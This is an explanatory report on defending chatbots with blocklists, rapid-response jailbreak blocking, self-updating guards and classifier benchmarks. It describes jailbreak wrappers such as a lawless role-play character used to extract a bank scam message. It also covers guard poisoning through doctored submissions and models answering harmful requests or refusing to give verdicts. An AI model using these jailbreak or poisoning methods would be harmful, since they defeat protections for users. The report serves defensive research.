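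| Label | Harmful (fraud) and jailbreak | If the policy on wrappers changes, staff can find the affected entries |
| Reviewer | Two labellers, by staff number | If one of them misread the policy, staff can recheck that person's entries |
| Date | 3 March, with the version of the policy | Staff can see which rules applied at the time |
| Scope | Public chatbot only | The entry won't block customers of a fiction-writing tool |
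| Action | Send for review | A broad pattern can flag prompts without blocking them |
| Expiry | 90 days, then a new check | Old entries don't stay on the list by default |

An embedding entry also needs the threshold and the name of the embedding model. If the provider changes that model, it has to recompute every stored embedding and choose new thresholds.

Published formats record less than this. A request to add an entry in Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* contains an identifier, a description and the text to match, so a customer would have to put the rest in the description or keep it elsewhere. Each example in Chen and colleagues' library has a prompt, a label, an embedding and a written explanation. The explanation is meant to help the classifier reason, but it could also help a reviewer decide whether to keep the example.

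Entries need an expiry date because models and policies change. Zhao and colleagues saw the share of toxic chatbot responses fall sharply after June 2023, which they attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models. A jailbreak may stop working after such an update, while its entry keeps blocking harmless prompts that match it. Expiry should trigger a check rather than automatic deletion, because people may still be using the attack.

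### Testing an entry before it blocks anyone

The simplest test is to run a new entry over old traffic and have someone read the matches. Suppose the provider runs the no-rules pattern over last month's million prompts and gets 60 matches. A reviewer reads them in about an hour, at the pace of the students who labelled borderline prompts, and finds 12 attacks and 48 harmless stories and games. If the entry had been active, four out of five of its blocks would have been mistakes. The engineer adds the requirement for "bank" and "password" and runs the entry again. It now matches 11 attacks and one harmless prompt, and she confirms that it still matches the attack that led to the entry.

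A test like this quickly exposes an entry such as "drug" that matches parts of words, because it produces suspiciously many matches. Commercial tools support this kind of test. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, customers can test filters and blocklists on a single sentence or a whole dataset. WSO2's product can report which phrase a blocked prompt matched and how similar it was, so an engineer can see what to fix. That setting is off by default, and turning it on for public users would reveal parts of the list.

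Testing on old traffic can't show which prompts an entry will match when the news or a new product changes what people ask about, so a provider can also run the entry on live traffic for a few days without letting it block anything. The filter in *Denied words* can flag a prompt and still process it. AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* lists "NONE" as a possible action for a custom word and has a separate field that records whether the word was detected. Real attacks get through during the trial, so for a severe harm it may be better to block immediately and read the matches the same day to catch mistakes before users complain.

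A provider with a long list has to test the complete list on harmless traffic at regular intervals, as well as testing each entry, and set a limit on the list's total false positive rate. If each of 10,000 entries blocked just one harmless prompt in a million, and they all blocked different ones, a test on a million harmless prompts would find no false positives for about 37% of the entries and only one for another 37%, so most entries would look accurate. Together, though, they would block 10,000 harmless prompts in a million, slightly more than the 9,990 that the invented classifier flags.

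## Extending a few confirmed attacks to block their variants

Someone who rewords the no-rules role-play may get past its blocklist entry. If the provider lists each new version only after a reviewer confirms it, every version works at least once. The provider can instead generate likely versions in advance from the one example it has.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a general strategy in which providers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples. They proposed it because people had publicly broken many earlier defences within hours of their release. When Anthropic announced stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025, it likewise expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to improve its defences rapidly in response.

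### Writing a thousand versions of one attack

Peng and colleagues began with one successful jailbreak for each of six strategies. They gave each jailbreak to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, along with a different harmful request. The model summarised the strategy and wrote a new jailbreak that applied it to the new request. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times per strategy. For the bank role-play, the results might include the same lawless character writing a fake invoice or a fake charity appeal.

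The generated attacks, together with harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations, went into five defences. Three of them build on familiar tools:

- **Regular expressions.** A model wrote a pattern for each attack. Software rejected any pattern that missed the attack, matched a known harmless prompt or took too long to run, and the model had up to five attempts to get it right.
- **Embedding classifier.** A simple statistical model learned to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless prompts.
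- **Retrained guard.** Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier from Meta, received further training on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.

The other two defences showed the guard the five most similar attacks as examples, or added a safety reminder to the user's prompt.

The retrained guard worked best. It cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks that used the same strategies for new requests, and by 93.6% for attacks that used altered versions of the strategies. Regular expressions cut the success rate more than 15-fold on the original strategies, but they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on the altered ones than the guard did.

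Most of the guard's improvement came from the generated attacks. About 12% of attacks across both test sets succeeded when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, compared with about 1.3% when all the generated attacks were added. Adding them only halved the success rate against regular expressions and the embedding classifier, so a provider that relies on patterns has less to gain from generating variants.

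All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts, but the retrained guard caused the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues had adjusted its threshold after training to keep its refusal rate the same as before. They concede that the guard may also have benefited from training on harmless prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. Two moderation tools had already filtered that collection, so it probably contained few harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for a notice warning customers about bank scams. People who write such prompts could be refused considerably more often than the test showed.

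A language model rather than a person judged whether each attack had succeeded. The experiment also assumed that the provider would detect successful attacks after the fact, which is often the hardest part. A version of the bank role-play that scored 0.02 might go unnoticed for months, however fast the provider could respond once it knew. Peng and colleagues also point out that blocking the next attempt is too late if a single answer could do catastrophic harm.

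### Adding examples without retraining

Chen and colleagues at Meta built a classifier that avoids retraining by looking up examples. For each new prompt, it finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones in its library. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model then reads the prompt alongside these four examples and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. The model can also compare the requests in the prompts, whereas a similarity threshold relies on distance alone.

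Chen and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds at once. Lowering the threshold step by step raises recall and usually lowers precision. If $R_k$ and $P_k$ are recall and precision at step $k$, the area is approximately

$$\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Suppose that two of five prompts are harmful and that a classifier ranks them first and third. Precision is 1 at the first harmful prompt and 2/3 at the second, so the area under the precision-recall curve is their average, 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate.

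Chen and colleagues added 1,691 labelled examples to the original library, which raised the score on a set of prompts for image generators from 0.229 to 0.791 without retraining. The average score across the original prompts and eight versions with altered spelling or spacing rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with only 212 added examples, and to 0.677 with all 1,691.

The added examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts, which makes the task easier. The harmless test prompts were all photo captions, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell captions from instructions to an image generator. The experiment is good evidence that new examples can adapt a classifier to unfamiliar traffic, but weaker evidence that a few examples would stop a new chatbot jailbreak.

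### Systems that update themselves

Someone still has to decide which prompts belong in such a library. Three newer systems automate this decision.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, treat an unusual prompt as a possible new attack. Their guard, based on the small language model GPT-2, represents each prompt $x$ as a list of numbers $f(x)$ and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

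$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ measures how the training prompts vary. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to differences in directions where the training prompts vary little. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold that 99% of training prompts fall below, the system immediately trains the guard on the new prompt, changing only a small part of the model.

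*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) starts from the model's answer instead. A language model rates each answer for harm from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or higher, it writes a rule that describes the form of the attack but not its topic. A rule learned from the bank role-play might be to refuse requests that use a character with no rules, whatever the user wants that character to write. For each later prompt, the system selects up to two relevant rules and decides whether to answer or refuse.

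*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) combines a list of known attacks with a check on the model's answers. The system compares each prompt with the roughly 2,400 attacks on the list, then with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. If the prompt passes, a second agent compares the model's answer with about 900 answers to past jailbreaks. When this agent catches an attack, the system adds the prompt to the list. The system also searches the web for new attack collections and papers, and nobody has to approve what it adds.

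| System | What triggers an update | What changes | How fast it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A prompt unlike the training data | Part of the guard model | A median of 2 training steps per type of attack, at 0.6 seconds each |
| Hu and Hooi | A harmful answer | A written rule | Attack success fell to near zero after the first 20 attacks of a type |
| Chang and colleagues | A harmful answer to a prompt that passed | The list of known attacks | Detection rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks |

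With its full library, GuardrailAgent detected 93.1% of attacks from the prompt alone and 93.9% when it also checked answers. That library already contained prompts from some of the attack methods in the test, so the rise from 3.3% to 80.0%, which began with an empty list, is better evidence of how well it detects new attacks. After a few examples, it detected almost all attacks built from a fixed template, but attacks in which a model rewrites every prompt remained harder to catch.

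The strategy summaries help catch reworded attacks. Chang and colleagues tried to reword 1,440 attacks until they no longer resembled anything on the list. They succeeded with 232, but comparing those with the summaries still caught all but 48.

These checks are slow and expensive for a service with heavy traffic. Running a prompt through both of GuardrailAgent's stages takes about ten seconds and costs about $0.009, or roughly $9,000 for the million prompts in our invented example. Hu and Hooi's system makes three times as many model calls as an unprotected model and takes 43% longer.

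The table also measures speed by the number of attacks rather than by days, and in these experiments attacks of one type arrived one after another. In the invented traffic, where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a type that made up 1% of the harmful prompts would take about two million prompts to produce its first 20 attacks. The system also has to detect an attack before it can learn from it. When Chang and colleagues looked at prompts that had drawn harmful answers from one model, the check on answers caught only 15.9% of those that the prompt checks had missed, so the other 84% would never reach the list.

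### Mistakes that nobody reviews

Unusual prompts are often harmless. The precision that Yang and colleagues report implies that their detector mistook about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts for new attacks. At that rate, the detector would add about 35,000 harmless prompts from the hypothetical million to the guard's training data, along with at most 1,000 harmful ones. Their experiment didn't test the effect of such mistakes, because they updated the guard only with attacks that the detector had correctly identified.

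After those updates, the guard's F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. But one of the ten attack types was harmful requests translated into Zulu. A guard could learn to stop these by blocking everything in Zulu, and a test on ordinary English prompts wouldn't reveal that.

In a test that Hu and Hooi report in their appendix, their system refused more harmless prompts as its memory grew, although they write in their abstract that it doesn't. The test used 250 harmless prompts designed to look harmful. Refusals rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6%, or 15 more prompts, after the system had learned from four types of attack. Hu and Hooi blame the classifier, which mistakes phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks, and say the growing memory isn't responsible. But the two causes are hard to separate, because the same mistake triggers no rule when the memory is empty.

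GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for the newer Llama Guard 4. In the invented million, 1.6% would be about 16,000 people. One of the blocked prompts asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome. It matched an entry in a public jailbreak collection, but judging by the published excerpt, that entry was also an ordinary request for a travel itinerary. Chang and colleagues attribute such errors to cautious matching, but a mislabelled entry seems the simpler explanation. The software chose its collections by their number of likes and downloads, and nobody checked the entries.

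Generated attacks can also be mislabelled. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking how to build a bomb, but it wrote one asking how to build a device that warns neighbours of an emergency. The prompt still had a jailbreak wrapper, so "attack" is the correct label only if the provider blocks jailbreak wrappers even when the request inside is harmless.

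Generating variants also multiplies reviewers' mistakes. In the invented example, 100 of the 870 entries were wrong when two reviewers had to agree. If a model writes 1,000 variants of each entry, the share of wrong examples stays at about 11%, but their number grows to 100,000. A guard trained on 1,000 versions of one harmless story mislabelled as attacks may block the story's whole genre.

Wrongly listing harmless examples as unsafe may also do more damage than the opposite mistake. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in their library to test how closely the classifier followed it. The classifier then flagged 99.49% of the harmless prompts it had previously passed, but called only 12.29% of the harmful prompts safe, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the underlying model's safety training. A few wrong labels would do far less harm than reversing them all, but the imbalance suggests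 that adding safe examples may not be enough to undo the effect of harmless examples wrongly listed as unsafe.

### Planted attacks

An attacker can cause such mistakes deliberately. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, built their own copy of the Rapid Response process and added 18 doctored submissions, enough to affect about 1% of the training data. The retrained guard blocked every harmless multiple-choice question in the test, compared with almost none without the doctored submissions. Other versions of the attack made it block 98% of harmless questions about professional law, or at least 95% of harmless prompts that mentioned ChatGPT. An attacker could use this to make a service useless for one profession, or to stop it answering questions about a competitor.

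A different set of planted submissions instead made the guard miss up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a feature the attacker had chosen.

Careful review of the submissions wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because each one was a real jailbreak that a reviewer would be right to confirm. The damage appeared only in the variants that a model wrote from it. Huang and colleagues tested two automatic defences. The first, a language model that screened submissions, missed 10.3% of the doctored ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine ones. The second was to write the variants with a model trained to resist prompt injection. This worked better, and cut false positives on law questions from 98% to zero. Huang and colleagues expect that more persistent attackers could defeat both.

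The experiment shows that this kind of poisoning is possible, but not that anyone has done it to a working service. The risk to the other self-updating systems is inferred rather than tested. GuardrailAgent, for example, trusts popular public collections, so an attacker could publish a collection and inflate its popularity.

A provider can catch some poisoning by having people read the generated variants as well as the original attacks. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, about 54 of the 3,000 generated examples came from doctored submissions. A random sample of 165 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Reading the sample would take under three hours at the pace of the students who labelled borderline prompts. Someone checking it might still dismiss a single multiple-choice question as an ordinary failure of the model that wrote it.

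Testing the updated guard on harmless traffic helps only if the provider breaks the results down by subject and format. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 were a multiple-choice question, blocking every multiple-choice question would add only 999 false positives to the 9,990 that the hypothetical classifier already produces.

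## How accurate automated classifiers are

The classifier in the invented example catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In published tests, the best real classifiers do about as well on plainly worded requests. On disguised requests, they miss more harmful prompts, flag far more harmless ones, or both. The tests also tend to include too few harmless prompts to show whether a classifier is accurate enough for traffic in which only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful.

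### Dedicated classifiers and general models

A dedicated classifier is a model trained on labelled prompts. The simplest ones give a weight to each word or short string of letters and add up the weights. DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), processes the whole prompt once and outputs a score for each category of harm. Larger classifiers, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, are language models trained further to write a verdict.

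The alternative is to instruct a general model, such as GPT-5.2, to judge the prompt. In the BELLS-O benchmark, Waibl and colleagues told each general model to output 1 if a prompt was harmful, 0 if it wasn't, and nothing else. A longer instruction that mentioned usage policies raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. The researchers used the short instruction for every model in the main tests, so the results understate how accurate Sonnet 4.6 can be.

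### How a score becomes a verdict

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe the step from score to verdict in detail. Their guard is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on Russian and English. Like any language model, it computes a number for every word that could come next. The software looks only at the numbers for "unsafe" and "safe", here $\ell_u$ and $\ell_s$, and turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1:

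$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_u-\ell_s)}}$$

If the number for "unsafe" is 0.49 higher than the number for "safe", the score is 0.62, the same as the bank role-play's. HiveTraceGuard-Pro would flag that prompt because its threshold is 0.5, which means it picks the more likely word. The invented provider, with a threshold of 0.9, would let it through.

Qwen3Guard labels prompts safe, controversial or unsafe, and the provider chooses between two modes for handling the controversial ones. It detected 94.9% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O in strict mode, which counts controversial prompts as harmful, and 82.3% in loose mode, which lets them through. A general model that outputs only 1 or 0 has no such setting, so the provider has to change the model's instruction to make it stricter or looser.

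Classifiers' recall can be compared fairly only at the same false positive rate, because lowering any classifier's threshold raises its recall. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the answering model refused. They tested probes, which are small classifiers that read the answering model's internal activations instead of the text. Probes add almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.

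On reworded and disguised prompts, probes that read the model's activations just before its reply caught 44% of the harmful ones, while the model itself refused 32%. But these probes largely tracked whether the model was about to refuse, so they are least useful when a jailbreak gets it to answer. Probes that read the activations at the end of the user's request depended less on whether the model would refuse, but did no better than ordinary text classifiers trained on the same examples.

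### How BELLS-O tested 33 systems

Waibl and colleagues, who don't sell guardrails, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The content moderation test used 1,100 harmful requests, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. The researchers wrote some of the harmful requests, took others from public datasets and generated the rest with a language model. Two of them approved every prompt, and they left out borderline cases. For a companion test on model answers, they generated 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless pairs of prompts and answers. One researcher checked 200 of the harmful pairs and all the harmless ones. They didn't use independent raters, so the reliability of the labels can't be estimated with kappa.

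The machine-written prompts may have favored some systems. In an early run, Ministral 3B, a small general model from the French company Mistral, detected about 97% of harmful requests and outperformed the other systems by a wide margin. A modified Mistral model had generated the prompts, so the researchers suspected that Ministral was responding to the style of a related model. They had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 machine-written requests, and Ministral's detection rate fell to 94% while no other system's changed materially. Some bias may remain, because Claude Haiku 4.5 helped select those requests and detected them 20 percentage points more often than the other requests, the largest gap of any system.

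The researchers applied 13 jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, which gave 6,406 prompts. They made another 9,069 by combining tricks around ten harmful requests and one harmless sentence. They also added two public collections of jailbreaks and two of prompt injections. They left out attacks spread over several messages, attacks tailored to a particular model, and live traffic.

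### Plainly worded requests

The table gives results for nine of the 24 systems that judged plain requests. The times and costs are for one prompt at a time.

| System | Kind | Harmful requests detected | False positive rate | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Dedicated | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
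| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Dedicated | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | Dedicated | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 64.6% | 0.0% | 0.68 | $0.11 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Dedicated | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

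The differences in detection among the top three are not statistically significant. Both dedicated and general classifiers include strong and weak systems, so a system's type does little to predict how well it detects plain requests. The best systems of both types detected 94% to 96% of harmful model answers.

A classifier with a good overall detection rate can still be weak in one category. The bank message belongs under harmful manipulation, which covers scams and phishing. Qwen3Guard detected 93% of requests in this category, but the average across all 24 systems was 74%, and OpenAI's moderation tool detected only 38%. The average for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was about 90%. A provider worried mainly about fraud could therefore choose badly if it looked only at the overall ranking.

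Guards find prompts from real users much harder to classify. Oblakov and colleagues ran 15 guards on ToxicChat, the collection of prompts to the Vicuna demo. The best guard had an F1 of 0.61, and Qwen3Guard 8B had 0.58. With 7% of prompts toxic, the invented classifier would have an F1 of about 0.91. Part of the gap must come from differing definitions, since ToxicChat's labellers weren't using any of these guards' policies. But a provider's policy will also differ from the one its guard learned, so the ToxicChat scores may be a better guide than the 94.9% to how a guard performs without further training.

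### What 300 harmless prompts can show

Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, which looks perfect. But the $3/n$ limit for samples with no harmful prompts applies to false alarms too. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of no flags among $n$ harmless prompts is $(1-f)^n$, and the limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

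Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 prompts it gives 1%, and Waibl and colleagues' slightly different method gives 1.3%. Even 1% is twenty times the 0.05% reported for one production system. In the invented million, a classifier that wrongly flagged none of 300 test prompts could still wrongly flag anywhere from zero to nearly 10,000 people, so its precision could be between about 9% and 100%.

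Repeating a test on the same prompts doesn't show how often a classifier would wrongly flag other harmless prompts. The researchers ran the content moderation tests five times and got almost the same results, but they used the same 300 harmless prompts each time. To show that a false positive rate is below 0.05%, a provider needs to test about 6,000 different harmless prompts with no errors, or about 9,500 with one error. At half a minute each, people could check 6,000 labels in 50 hours, which is practical, but the prompts also have to resemble the provider's traffic.

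The differences between the leading systems are just as uncertain. Among 300 prompts, gpt-oss-120b's false alarm rate of 0.3% amounts to one false alarm, and Ministral's 1.7% to five. Lakera Guard's 20.3% amounts to about 61, far too many to be due to chance.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The researchers compared 14 general models with five dedicated detectors on jailbreaks and prompt injection. The table shows seven of these systems, with rates averaged over the datasets for each task and rounded to whole percentages.

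| System | Kind | Jailbreaks detected | False positives, jailbreak sets | Injections detected | False positives, injection sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 82% | 8% | 46% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 78% | 14% | 46% | Under 1% |
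| PIGuard | Dedicated | 73% | 59% | 92% | Under 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Dedicated | 52% | 31% | 58% | Under 1% |

Lakera Guard detected the most jailbreaks (95.3%), but it had an 81.9% false positive rate. Almost all of its false positives were harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmless because they judged prompts by intent rather than form. On role-play and similar psychological tricks, Lakera Guard flagged 99% of the harmful requests and 94% of the harmless ones, so its verdict is almost no help in telling them apart. GPT-5.2 flagged 95% of the harmful requests and 19% of the harmless ones. For prompts like the bank role-play, it can usually tell a request for a scam message from a harmless request in the same wrapper.

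If a provider forbids the wrappers themselves, all 6,406 wrapped prompts in the researchers' own set count as attacks, whether or not they are harmful. By that standard, Lakera Guard detected about 81% of attacks and GPT-5.2 about 74%. Lakera Guard's lead grows from about one percentage point to more than seven, and neither system has any false positives, because every prompt in the set is wrapped.

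Changing the definition would do little to reduce Lakera Guard's false alarms in the invented traffic, though. The million prompts include 4,000 harmless requests in wrappers, and at a rate of 81.9% Lakera Guard would flag about 3,300 of them. At the 20.3% rate measured on plain harmless requests, it would also flag about 200,000 of the other 995,000 harmless prompts. Ordinary requests would therefore cause about 60 times as many false alarms as those in wrappers. The researchers used Lakera Guard's default settings, which a provider with so many false alarms would presumably change.

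The 81.9% figure is less precise than it looks because it gives three datasets equal weight, and in one of them all 836 harmless prompts wrap the same sentence. Lakera Guard flagged 96% of those prompts, but only 54% on the researchers' own set, which uses 100 different harmless requests. Scoring rules also affect the general models' results. When Anthropic's own safety filter stopped a Claude model from replying, the researchers counted that as a "harmful" verdict. Without those cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate on the jailbreak sets would be 3.5% instead of 14.4%.

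Even the better systems are weak against one technique that changes only how the text looks. Of the 19 systems, 17 caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts disguised this way. The two that caught more also flagged most of the harmless prompts disguised in the same way.

Dedicated detectors identify prompt injections more accurately than general models do, and PIGuard does so with hardly any false alarms. This is largely because the researchers instructed the general models to judge whether a prompt was harmful, rather than whether it contained an injection. In one of the two datasets, many of the planted instructions would do little harm, and the best general model detected only half of the injections. In the other dataset, GPT-5.2 detected 96%, close to PIGuard's 99%. Instructing the general models to look for injections might narrow the gap, but the researchers didn't try this.

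### Why the 2025 results looked different

In 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* used an earlier version of the benchmark, BELLS, to compare six general models with five dedicated products, and reached the simpler conclusion that detecting misuse requires general capabilities. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.926. The best dedicated product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and was itself an instructed general model, GPT-3.5.

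The choice of tests probably explains part of the change. In 2025 every product had to handle both jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, and the ranking used a single overall score. LLM Guard recognised many known jailbreaks but detected no plain harmful requests in nine of 11 categories. Meta's Prompt Guard detected at most 20% in any category. These products look for the form of an attack, which a plain request doesn't have. For BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues tested each dedicated system only on the task it was built for, except Lakera Guard, which is sold for both tasks.

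Newer guards seem to explain the rest of the difference between the two studies. The 2025 study also tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta built for content moderation, on plain harmful requests. It did worse than every general model, and it did poorly again in BELLS-O. If it had been the only content moderation guard in BELLS-O, general models would still have looked better. Qwen3Guard and several similar guards, which the 2025 study did not test, closed the gap between guards and general models.

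The two studies largely agree on jailbreaks, since general models were still better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones in the same wrapper. The 2025 study also found that models often answered requests that they correctly classified as harmful when asked separately. The rate was about 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over 50% for Mistral Large, which is a reason to run a separate check even when the answering model is capable.

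The 2025 survey of jailbreak guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues is harder to compare with either study, because its attack success rate depends on the model answering the prompts as well as the guardrail. BELLS-O doesn't use an answering model, so the 9.5% of jailbreaks that GPT-5.2 missed is an upper limit on the share that would have succeeded. The survey also covers only jailbreaks, so it couldn't have shown that the best kind of classifier depends on the task.

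### Exchanging one error for the other

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a guard that runs on an ordinary processor. The researchers had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 public prompts, trained much smaller models on those labels, and tested them on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. Every model used a threshold of 0.5. The last column of the table applies the measured error rates to the invented million.

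| Classifier | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision in the test | Precision in the invented million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | 22.9% | 10.3% | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 26.4% | 4.8% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 29.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% | 1.8% |

All three classifiers missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts. DistilBERT missed the fewest but also flagged the most harmless prompts, at 10.3%. Llama Guard 3 might catch as many harmful prompts if its threshold were lowered until it flagged the same share of harmless ones, so the results don't show that DistilBERT is better at detection. Precision was high only because nine out of ten test prompts were harmful. The figures in the last column are probably too pessimistic, since many of the 600 harmless prompts were chosen because they looked harmful.

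The choice of training method can also reduce false positives at the expense of recall. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues normally gave extra weight to rare categories of harm. Removing this weighting from one of their smallest models made it more likely to label any input safe, so its false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0% and its recall fell from 48.7% to 26.0%.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro is the clearest example of the trade-off between missing harmful prompts and flagging harmless ones, because its developers repeatedly tried to reduce both errors and couldn't. They disguised harmful and harmless training prompts in the same ways, for example by replacing characters, so that the model wouldn't treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. On undisguised Russian requests, the released model missed 4.1% of harmful prompts and flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. On disguised requests, it missed 12.3%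 and flagged 13.9%. The developers added training data in six rounds and changed the training objective once, but repeatedly found that the model either caught more disguised harmful prompts and blocked more harmless ones, or blocked fewer harmless ones and missed more harmful ones. The best single threshold they found, 0.532, made almost no difference.

Oblakov and colleagues kept their model at 0.6 billion parameters throughout, so they can't tell whether the data or the model's size was the obstacle. Their results for other guards suggest that size matters. On the same disguised requests, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 21% of harmful prompts and flagged 12% of harmless ones, while the 8-billion-parameter version missed 15% and flagged 5%. A larger guard can reduce both errors, though it is slower and costs more to run.

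More capable general models don't reliably detect more jailbreaks. In BELLS-O, GPT-5.4 had a lower false positive rate on jailbreak sets than GPT-5.2 (12.5% against 15.9%) but detected fewer jailbreaks (86.4% against 90.5%). Waibl and colleagues compared six such pairs. The newer or larger model had a lower false positive rate in five of them, but in three of those five it also detected less.

Error rates can also change sharply on new material. Oblakov and colleagues set aside one collection before development and tested the finished model on it once. The model wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe chatbot replies (56%), compared with 4.3% on a collection used during development. The 71 replies were unusually difficult because they all came from conversations in which a user was attempting an attack, but a provider's guard has to judge such replies too.

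### Speed and running cost

A classifier that runs before the model answers delays every user. In BELLS-O, dedicated classifiers were typically about five times as fast as general models on plain requests and about 37 times as fast on the jailbreak sets. Most dedicated classifiers took less than half a second, while GPT-5.2 took about one second. Part of the difference is network time. The researchers called all the general models over the internet but ran many of the dedicated classifiers on rented graphics processors, where the timings exclude network delays. Among systems called over the internet, the dedicated ones were still about three times as fast on content moderation.

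Small classifiers don't need a graphics processor. On a six-core desktop processor, da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured a median of 24 milliseconds per prompt for DistilBERT and 128 milliseconds for a compressed version of their 0.5-billion-parameter model. A classifier based on word counts took about one millisecond, but it flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts. Speed also depends on the software that runs the model. HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 14 milliseconds in one configuration and 33 in another.

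Cost depends heavily on how many prompts the hardware processes together. Qwen3Guard 8B cost about $0.13 per 1,000 requests when it processed them one at a time, and about $0.004 in batches of up to 512 on a cheaper processor. For the hypothetical million prompts, that is about $130 or $4. Batching suits a busy service, but each prompt has to wait for its batch to finish. GPT-5.2 would cost about $490 for a million short requests. On the jailbreak and injection sets, whose prompts are often longer, GPT-5.2 cost $1.05 per 1,000 prompts and PIGuard cost $0.07.

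All of these costs are low compared with the estimated $900 to $2,600 for having people read the prompts flagged by the hypothetical classifier. Even running GPT-5.2 on all one million prompts would cost less than that if the prompts are short. A provider can therefore save more by choosing a classifier with fewer false alarms than by choosing the one that is cheapest to run.

Some classifiers also fail to give a verdict. gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about 20% of plain requests, usually because it refused to respond. Waibl and colleagues left those prompts out of the model's error rates, but a provider would have to either block them or let them through unchecked.

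Commercial services can also change without notice. Over about six months, Lakera Guard's false positive rate on plain requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because of an update. GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by 4.3 percentage points even though the researchers specified the same model version both times, and they couldn't find the cause.

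## Combining classifiers, lists and human review

A provider with a single classifier can usually catch more attacks only by flagging more harmless prompts. With a second check, it can block a prompt if either check flags it, which catches more attacks, or only if both do, which blocks fewer harmless prompts. The benefit depends on how often the two checks make mistakes on the same prompts.

### Blocking on any flag or only on agreement

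Suppose the first check has recall $r_1$ and false positive rate $f_1$. The second check may do better or worse on prompts that the first has already flagged, so its rates have to be conditional. Write $r_{2\mid 1}$ for its recall on harmful prompts that the first check flagged, and $r_{2\mid \bar 1}$ for its recall on those that the first check missed. The false positive rates $f_{2\mid 1}$ and $f_{2\mid \bar 1}$ are the equivalents for harmless prompts. If the provider blocks on any flag, the overall rates are

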